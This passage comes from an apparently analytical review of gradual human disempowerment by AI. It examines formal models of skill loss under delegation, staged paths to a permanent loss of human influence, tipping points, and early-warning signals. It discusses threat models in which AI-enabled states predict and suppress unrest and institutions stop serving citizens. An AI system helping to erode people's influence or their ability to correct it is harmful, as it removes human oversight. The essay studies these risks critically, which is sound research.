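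His list of warning signs is more useful. It includes how long experts stay in prevention jobs, how often people challenge AI recommendations, and how much longer human decisions take than automated ones. If governments delegated more every year while their experts stayed and kept successfully challenging AI recommendations, that would be evidence against the fourth and fifth steps. A drop in the number of challenges would be ambiguous on its own, because people also object less when a system makes fewer mistakes.

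### Equations for losing a skill

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model the middle of Sahoo's loop, where people delegate and lose their skills, and they write down both halves of the feedback. They are electrical engineers at Kyungpook National University in South Korea. Let *H* be human skill, *D* the share of tasks that people delegate and *K* the capability of the AI, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

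rate of change of *H* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

rate of change of *D* = *D*(1 − *D*)[γ(*K* − *H*) + δ*D*]

In the first equation, people learn by practising the tasks they keep, at a rate set by α, and forget as they delegate, at a rate set by β. The small number ε, which Park and colleagues set at 0.01, lets someone with no skill begin to learn. In the second equation, people delegate more when others are delegating (δ) and when the AI is better than they are (γ), so losing skill leads them to delegate more and lose further skill.

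Park and colleagues estimate the forgetting rate from four studies. In one, students who had practised with GPT-4 over four sessions scored 17% lower than other students on an exam taken without it. In another, after doctors had used AI for 12 weeks to help find growths in the bowel, their detection rate without it was 21% lower. The other two concern satellite navigation and autopilots. Park and colleagues acknowledge that these fits cannot confirm the model, since one number can always be adjusted to match one result.

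Their stronger test uses the mathematics scores of 15-year-olds in 15 countries from 2003 to 2022. With only three adjustable numbers, the model accounts for about 95% of the variation in 102 average scores. But Park and colleagues use internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation, and most of these pupils took the tests before ChatGPT existed. They also feed the adoption figures into the model instead of using it to predict them. The scores therefore test only the first equation, not the claim that people delegate more as they become less skilled.

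In the paper's simulations, people's skill stays above 0.80 while the AI's capability is below 0.80, then drops to 0.59 at a capability of 0.85 and 0.16 at 0.90. The simulations don't establish whether real societies have such tipping points. In the simulations, requiring people to do 20% of their tasks unaided preserves 92% more skill than no such rule. An employer could test that prediction by giving some teams regular days without AI and, after a year, comparing how well they and other teams work unaided.

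The prediction about recovery is less secure. Park and colleagues write that once skill is close to zero, even removing the AI cannot restore it in any practical time, because relearning takes about 1/(αε), or 100/α. But under their own first equation, each bit of regained skill speeds up further learning when nobody delegates, and skill climbs from near zero to half its maximum in about 4.6/α. If the learning rate α were 0.5 a year, an invented value, this would take nine years instead of two hundred. Recovery would still be slow at the much lower rate of 0.013 that they estimate from the school scores. In the model, though, skill stays near zero because people keep delegating. A government worried about this should therefore ask whether people would be willing to stop using the AI, as well as whether they could relearn the skill.

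*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) also proves that, in its model, delegation can bring short-term gains and long-term losses. Losing skill is different from losing influence, since a driver who relies on GPS can get worse at navigating and still choose the destination. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) develops this distinction and describes how people might keep control over what they care about without directly controlling AI systems. To get from skill to political power, Park and colleagues would need another equation, perhaps one for how well citizens can judge and replace those who govern them.

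### When lost influence counts as permanent

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a preprint by Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki, concentrates on the end of the path. The Sienickis write the route through gradual delegation as four stages:

1. People and institutions transfer important decisions to AI.
2. People's meaningful influence erodes.
3. Realistic means of restoring that influence disappear.
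4. The loss becomes permanent.

They insist that each transition needs its own evidence and that delegation alone does not lead to the last stage. Their variable *H*-agency represents the influence people have at a given time, from 0 (none) to 1 (strong). They have not calibrated it and leave open how to count influence that is unevenly spread. If a hundred owners controlled everything, as in the earlier example of obedient AI, *H*-agency could be close to 1 or 0, depending on whose influence counted.

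A second quantity, *Q*-agency, is the probability that people avoid a permanent loss of influence once a dangerous process is under way. It can be high even when *H*-agency is low. After 1945, the Japanese had little influence over how their country was run because their government had to follow the orders of an occupying army. But the occupiers intended to leave, and Japan regained its sovereignty in 1952. A country that still made all its own decisions but was about to sign away the power to change them would have high *H*-agency and low *Q*-agency.

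The Sienickis set a high standard for permanence. Even if people have failed to regain their influence by 2100, they might regain it later, so anyone who claims they never will has to explain why every realistic route back would stay closed. Kulveit and colleagues assume permanence. Sahoo comes somewhat closer to meeting the standard by arguing that rebuilding human expertise would have to compete for money with AI systems that appear to do the job better. This is a reason to expect governments not to rebuild it, but a scandal, a war or a new party could still change their minds.

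*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also separates two ways of reaching an existential outcome:

total probability = *P*(catastrophe) × *P*(permanent loss, given catastrophe) + *P*(permanent loss without catastrophe)

The total risk of permanent loss is the risk of loss through a catastrophe plus the risk of loss without one. Kasirzadeh's path belongs to the first part, and a slow loss of influence without a collapse belongs to the second. Suppose a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and a 20% chance of causing permanent loss if it does, while permanent loss without a catastrophe has a 3% chance. The total is 2% plus 3%, or 5%. Anyone who estimated only the risk from catastrophes would miss more than half of it.

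The formula follows from the rules of probability and holds whatever AI does, so it cannot support either account. It also divides the risk from catastrophe into two factors but leaves the gradual risk as a single number. The Sienickis then write misaligned AI, misuse, organisational failure and competition between developers as unspecified functions of the factors that might drive them, but they give no such function for gradual delegation.

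They are more concrete about what could keep delegation reversible, listing independent backup systems, staff who have kept their skills, and rehearsed procedures for switching over. An inspector can check for each of these, so the third stage is easier to test than it looks from the notation.

### What the notation adds

The table covers only the last three of the five questions because all four papers name what changes and what it affects. The observations in the last column are suggestions, except for Sahoo's warning signs and Park and colleagues' predictions.

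| | How strongly and how fast? | Under what conditions? | What would count against it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chin | No figures | None on the arrows | Displaced workers keeping an adequate income and a say |
| Sahoo | 8% and 9% a year, from loosely related studies | Delegation and disuse, with a threshold of unknown value | Experts staying and winning challenges as delegation grows |
| Park and colleagues | Forgetting rates from four studies | AI that outperforms people, plus peer pressure | Skills holding up under heavy delegation, or returning quickly without AI |
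| *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* | No figures | Every realistic route back closed | Institutions taking delegated powers back |

Mathematics helps Park and colleagues the most, because their equations make predictions that data could refute and let a reader see that their claim about recovery does not follow. It lets the Sienickis clearly distinguish having little influence from having no way to regain it. Sahoo's equation shows that he assumes institutions never relearn, which is not apparent from his prose. His formula for delegation, however, adds nothing to the sentence "outrage and lost skill lead to more delegation". Chin's boxes likewise mostly repeat the prose, and they leave out its qualifications.

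On tax revenue, Kulveit and colleagues wrote that "we might begin to lose" one of the main drivers of democracy. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), a position paper that proposes taxing the use of AI, repeats their argument but drops the qualification, stating that governments "will become far less responsive" to citizens. It supports this with the claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is weak evidence for changing "might" to "will", because the World Bank classes Saudi Arabia and Oman as high-income countries, and both governments have long used oil money to provide public jobs and services.

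Formal work could also define disempowerment more precisely, as *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) does for one person who takes advice from an AI. Its score is the value the person could have secured alone minus the value they can expect when relying on the advice, judged by their original goals. Someone who could have reached 70 alone but can expect only 60 with the adviser scores 10, and a helpful adviser produces a negative score. The measure leaves out cases in which the AI changes what the person wants, which account for much of the worry about culture. It is also hard to extend to a whole society, because nobody can observe how the same society would have fared without AI.

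The four chains mostly run in one direction. Jedlička would prefer scenarios that branch depending on how people react. Park and colleagues' model can end with people either keeping or losing their skills, but no one in it organises to change the rules.

None of these papers formalises the central claim of Kulveit and colleagues, that institutions serve people less when they need them less. A first attempt could be quite simple. Let *R* be a government's responsiveness to its citizens, *N* its need for their work and taxes, and *V* the strength of elections and courts, each from 0 to 100:

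*R* = *a* × *N* + *b* × *V*

Even with perfect elections, the score of a government that stops needing its citizens falls from 100 to 30 if *a* is 0.7 and *b* is 0.3, but only to 80 if *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.8. Elections and courts might also weaken as the need for citizens falls, which would lower both scores. Much of the dispute between Kulveit and his critics is about the size of *a* and whether *V* depends on *N*. The studies of oil revenue and local taxes are relevant to both questions, but none of the formal papers uses them to estimate either.

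## Is there a point of no return?

Even a steep fall in human influence is an existential catastrophe only if people cannot reverse it. Both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. think a slow decline could pass a point after which people cannot recover, but neither says where that point is. Whether such a point exists depends on how people regain lost influence, which they also leave unsettled.

### Thresholds in the two accounts

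Kasirzadeh's graph has a line labelled "critical threshold" on a severity scale from 0 to 100. The numbers are illustrative. In a footnote, she lists what someone setting a real threshold should consider: the likelihood and impact of each risk, how earlier risks reached critical points, what experts agree on, and new developments that call for an update. She leaves setting the value to other work.

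This list is better suited to a limit that people choose than to a threshold that they discover, which is what the accumulative hypothesis needs. A panel of experts can agree on a speed limit for a bend in the road and revise it every few years. Its decision doesn't change the speed at which a car leaves the road, which depends on the tyres and the surface.

Kasirzadeh also leaves unclear which quantity has to cross the threshold. The graph shows the severity of disruption, the hypothesis concerns falling resilience, and in the MISTER story she calls the cyberattack "the tipping point". A regulator could not tell from this whether to monitor the damage already done or society's ability to withstand more.

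Kasirzadeh acknowledges much of this gap. She wants researchers to check models of the feedback loops against historical data and controlled experiments. She also asks which signals might show that balancing feedback will soon fail to contain an escalating process. She thinks catastrophe theory, the mathematics of how gradual changes cause sudden jumps, suits the problem well but is too technical for her article. Her clearest statement about recovery is that a system's capacity to correct itself diminishes as the effects of AI accumulate.

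In the abstract of their preprint, Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of influence "effectively irreversible", but they don't specify a level at which it becomes irreversible. Identifying the tipping points beyond which human influence is "critically compromised" is one of the questions they leave for future research. Most of their reasons for expecting irreversibility concern the tools people would use to regain influence.

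One such tool is bargaining power. Workers who lose a strike can normally try again, but a second strike achieves little once AI can do their jobs.

Revolt is the last resort, but Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state with advanced AI could predict unrest and stop it before it put any pressure on the government. East Germany failed to do this with a secret police of about 90,000 full-time staff and roughly twice as many informants, and the regime collapsed in 1989. On 9 October some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces let them pass, much as the Alpha unit held back in Moscow two years later. The economist Timur Kuran argued in *Now Out of Never* (1991) that the revolution surprised nearly everyone because people had hidden their opinions until they saw others protest. An AI system would therefore have to predict what people might do in circumstances they had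 not yet faced.

The third reason, law that people cannot understand, is the weakest. A legislature can repeal rules without understanding every clause, as France did when its Civil Code of 1804 replaced varying local customs. Repeal takes political power more than legal knowledge, so this argument largely depends on the other two.

### When people need influence to regain influence

What these reasons have in common is that people need some influence to win back more. Two equations with invented numbers show why this matters. Let *x* be human influence, from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as people could have), and let *p* be the amount of influence that pressure from AI removes each year. The strength of recovery, *g*, is 0.4. If people need influence to regain influence, then

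d*x*/d*t* = *g* × *x* × (1 − *x*) − *p*

where d*x*/d*t* is the yearly rate of change. Recovery is slow when people have little influence to use, and also when they have lost little and so have little to regain. If recovery does not depend on how much influence people still have, the equation is

d*x*/d*t* = *g* × (1 − *x*) − *p*

The earlier test of Jedlička's criticism used the same two kinds of pushback, but now the pressure can change. The table shows where influence settles.

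| Pressure *p* | First equation: influence settles at | First equation: people recover from anything above | Second equation: influence settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| 0.11 | 0 | No level | 0.73 |

In the first equation, raising the pressure from 0.05 to 0.09 reduces people's influence by about 0.2, but they lose all of it once the pressure exceeds 0.10. In the second, each extra 0.01 of pressure reduces their influence by 0.025, and they regain it when the pressure eases.

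Regaining influence also requires a lower pressure than keeping it. People could maintain their influence at 0.66 under a pressure of 0.09. Once their influence has fallen to 0.3, they recover only if the pressure drops below 0.084, and at 0.1 only if it drops below 0.036. With no influence left, they never recover, even if the pressure disappears.

The point of no return comes after the threshold, and how long after depends on how much people can reduce the pressure. Suppose influence has settled at 0.66 and the pressure then rises to 0.11. Influence takes about 27 years to fall to 0.3 and less than six more to reach zero. If people brought the pressure back to 0.09 within about 25 years, they would recover. After that, they would need to reduce it further.

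The first equation can also describe the collapse Kasirzadeh has in mind, if *x* stands for how well society functions. Suppose a shock removes 0.5 from *x*. At a pressure of 0.05, this leaves *x* at about 0.35, and society recovers. At a pressure of 0.09, the same shock leaves *x* at about 0.16, which is too low for recovery. This rise in pressure reduces the largest shock society can absorb from 0.71 to 0.32, but reduces its functioning only from 0.85 to 0.66. Her hypothesis depends on this pattern, which the attack in MISTER is too large to demonstrate.

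### Which kind of recovery is realistic?

Kasirzadeh's remark about self-correction and the reasons Kulveit and colleagues give for irreversibility both fit the first equation. But neither work shows that real societies behave this way, and people have sometimes regained influence from a very low level. In 1964, only about 7% of Black adults in Mississippi were registered to vote. By 1967, after Congress passed the Voting Rights Act and federal officials came to register them, about 60% were. Black Mississippians had campaigned for the right to vote at great risk, but much of the power that enforced that right came from outside the state.

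If all of humanity lost its influence, there would be no outsiders to help, which is a good reason to take the first equation seriously. But the result changes if even a little recovery does not depend on influence. Replacing *x* × (1 − *x*) with (*x* + 0.2) × (1 − *x*) adds such recovery, where the 0.2 might represent machines instructed to return control to people after a failure. Influence can still collapse suddenly, but people now recover even from zero influence once the pressure falls below 0.08. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that the loss is permanent only if every realistic way to recover stays blocked.

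Both equations also take the pressure as given, but people partly control it through taxes, laws and what they buy. If they lose that control as their influence falls, the first equation understates the danger. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more profit a rule costs a company, the more the company gains by evading it. But the pressure might also fall without anyone choosing to reduce it, for example because of a chip shortage or a series of costly AI failures.

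### Slower recovery as an early warning

If the first equation is roughly right, there could be a warning before the collapse, because people take longer to recover from small setbacks as the pressure approaches 0.10. At 0.05, a small loss shrinks to about a third of its size in 3.5 years. At 0.09 this takes 7.9 years, and at 0.099 it takes 25. In the second equation it takes 2.5 years at any pressure.

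The ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues reviewed this effect, known as critical slowing down, in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), which Kasirzadeh cites in passing. They explained that slower recovery can be detected in ordinary records. Each measurement is closer to the previous one, because the system has not yet recovered from the last disturbance. Swings also become larger, because new disturbances arrive before the effects of old ones have faded. In the first equation, the variance of the swings more than doubles between pressures of 0.05 and 0.09 if the disturbances stay the same.

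Experiments have confirmed the effect in simple living systems. Annelies Veraart and colleagues (2012) grew cyanobacteria under increasingly stressful light and repeatedly diluted them. The bacteria recovered more slowly from each dilution as they neared collapse. Stephen Carpenter and colleagues (2011) gradually added predatory fish to a lake and detected warning signals more than a year before its food web had finished changing.

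There is even some evidence from human societies. In *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (2021), Scheffer and colleagues used tree rings in old timber to reconstruct yearly building activity in what is now the US Southwest. Before several upheavals in which people abandoned their way of life, they found signs that the societies were recovering more slowly from disturbances. The results suggest that these societies had already become fragile before the upheavals, which had usually been attributed to drought. This is the closest evidence on thresholds to Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, but it does not support the claim that such transitions are irreversible, because the Pueblo peoples reorganised and their descendants still live in the region.

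The method has performed much worse outside controlled experiments. Sarah Burthe and colleagues (2016) examined 126 long-term records of freshwater and marine species for abrupt changes and for the two usual signals, variance and the similarity between successive measurements. A signal and an abrupt change occurred together in only 9% of cases for variance and 13% for similarity. False alarms were more common than missed changes. Duncan O'Brien and colleagues (2023) tested a wider range of indicators on plankton from lakes around the world and found that most did no better than chance. They also found few abrupt changes of the kind the theory describes.

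Financial markets are closer to the economies that Kulveit and colleagues discuss. Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues (2016) studied major crashes in American and European stock markets over the past century. Prices became more variable before the crashes but showed no critical slowing down, so the crashes were probably not tipping points in this sense.

Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings (2012) pointed out that researchers tend to choose systems they already know collapsed, a problem that also affects the Pueblo study. Boettiger and Hastings simulated systems that had collapsed purely by chance and found that these often showed apparent warning signs. A fair test has to include societies that survived and count how many of them showed the same signs.

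There would also be too little data on human influence, even if someone measured it perfectly once a year. In the first equation, about 75% of any deviation carries over to the next year at a pressure of 0.05, and about 88% at 0.09. By the usual formula for sampling error, telling these figures apart with reasonable confidence would take roughly 160 yearly measurements at each level of pressure, and AI is unlikely to develop that slowly. A sudden rise in pressure from 0.05 to 0.12 would also skip the stage at which recovery slows.

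Slower recovery does not prove that a threshold is near, either. If *g* falls from 0.4 to 0.2 in the second equation, recovery takes twice as long, but there is no threshold to cross. A court system with a growing backlog might be an example of slower recovery without a threshold.

A more practical approach is to cause a small, safe disturbance and time the recovery, as Veraart did by diluting her bacteria. The drill proposed earlier, in which an organisation temporarily takes its work back from AI, would do this. A few drills could show, without a century of observations, that recovery was getting slower, though they would not reveal where the threshold lies.

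### A specified threshold in politics

Political thresholds can be defined more precisely than they are in the two accounts. Omelchenko (2026), in *Crisis, Disengagement, and Structural Realignment*, defines one for the growth of radical parties, meaning parties outside the mainstream, on the left or the right, that recruit voters from it. The model is not about AI, but it separates two kinds of crisis that the slow accounts tend not to distinguish.

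Let *S* be the share of voters who support radical parties. Mainstream voters join these parties at a rate set by β, which includes people who move to one extreme in reaction to the growth of the other. Radical voters return to the mainstream at the rate μ. In the simplest version, where left and right behave alike,

d*S*/d*t* = *S* × [β × (1 − *S*) − μ]

The threshold is β = μ. Radical support dies out if β is below μ, no matter how high it starts. If β is above μ, support settles at 1 − μ/β, provided the parties start with at least a few supporters.

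A crisis can affect this system in two ways. It can move voters without changing the rates, for example by making some of them give up on mainstream parties for a while. Omelchenko calls this a state shock. Radical parties recruit from these disengaged voters at a rate set by δ, and their support initially grows if the disengaged share of mainstream voters exceeds

(μ − β) / (δ − β)

Suppose μ is 0.22, β is 0.18 and δ is 0.38. A crisis then sets off a surge only if it alienates more than 20% of mainstream voters. The surge fades as disengaged voters return to the mainstream or run out, and the system ends up where it would have been without the crisis. If β were 0.21, just below the threshold, alienating 6% would be enough. A society near the threshold is therefore easier to disturb, much as Kasirzadeh expects, but it still recovers.

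The other possibility is a structural shock, which permanently changes the rates, perhaps by damaging trust in institutions. Such changes can accumulate. Suppose that β starts at 0.18 and each of four crises raises it by 0.015. After two crises β is 0.21, and radical support still dies out eventually. The third crisis need not be worse than the others, but it takes β to 0.225, past the threshold of 0.22, and support settles at about 2%. After the fourth it settles at about 8%.

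In an earlier paper, *Threshold Dynamics of Voter Radicalization on the Probability Simplex* (2026), Omelchenko proved that a simpler version of the model cannot produce this staircase while the rates stay fixed. The system's long-run state depends only on the rates, however many temporary shocks hit it. If that is true of societies more generally, the number of disruptions matters less to Kasirzadeh's hypothesis than whether each one causes lasting change. A two-day blackout might cause none, while an emergency law that allows permanent surveillance would cause a great deal, even if nobody noticed a crisis.

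The model would be wrong if repeated crises kept raising the long-run level of radical support even though recruitment and return rates had not changed. To check this, researchers would have to measure those rates separately from election results, for instance by interviewing the same voters repeatedly.

Nobody has fitted the model to data. Omelchenko illustrates it with four German federal elections, counting the right-wing AfD and the left-wing Die Linke as radical. Their combined share of all eligible voters was 9.5% in 2013, 16.6% in 2017, 11.6% in 2021 and 24.4% in 2025. He interprets 2017 as a temporary surge and the last two results as successive steps of a staircase. But he chose the values of β to reproduce the 2021 and 2025 results, so, as he acknowledges, matching them doesn't test the model. Fitting such models is possible in principle, since Alexandria Volkening and colleagues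 fitted a related one to American polls, though to forecast elections rather than to find a threshold.

Past this threshold, radical support grows gradually from zero, and it dies out again if β falls back below μ, so the threshold is not a point of no return. The main reason is that radical parties lose a fixed proportion of their supporters each year, not a fixed number. If AI likewise took a fixed proportion of people's remaining influence each year, the first equation for human influence would no longer produce a sudden collapse. Influence would decline smoothly as the pressure rose and return once it eased. So even if people need influence to regain influence, there may still be no point of no return. That also depends on how the pressure works when little influence is left, which neither account describes.

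### When going back below the threshold is not enough

A small addition to the model can make crossing the political threshold much harder to reverse. In *Below-threshold Bistability and Implementation Lag in a Simplex Model* (2026), Omelchenko assumes that mainstream voters become alienated all the time, not only during crises. Radical parties can then keep recruiting from a large pool of alienated voters even when they attract few people directly from the mainstream.

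In his main example, radical parties can grow from almost nothing only if β exceeds 2.6. Once established, they disappear only if β falls to about 2.0. Between those values, a country might have either no radical voters or a stable radical minority, depending on its past. If a government brought β back from 2.7 to 2.5, established radical parties would survive even though β was below the level they needed to emerge. Both slow accounts depend on this kind of irreversibility, although a large enough reduction in β would still reverse the change.

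The example is not a realistic picture of a democracy. With the rates Omelchenko chose, 80% of the electorate is alienated even with no radical voters. He did not calibrate this model either. The example proves that such a trap is possible in a simple political system, but not that any country is in one.

Omelchenko also distinguishes the date a government adopts a policy from the date the policy starts to work. Germany passed an integration law in August 2016, but the average wait for an integration course rose from 17 weeks that year to 30.5 weeks in 2019. The target was six weeks. He does not claim that the delay increased support for radical parties. In his simulations, voters respond some time after the policy starts to work, and faster implementation shortens this second delay only a little.

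Such delays would matter for human influence too. In the earlier example, people had about 25 years to bring the pressure back from 0.11 to 0.09. A law passed in year 20 would be too late if it took eight years to work, because influence would have fallen to 0.26 by then and a pressure of 0.09 would no longer be low enough.
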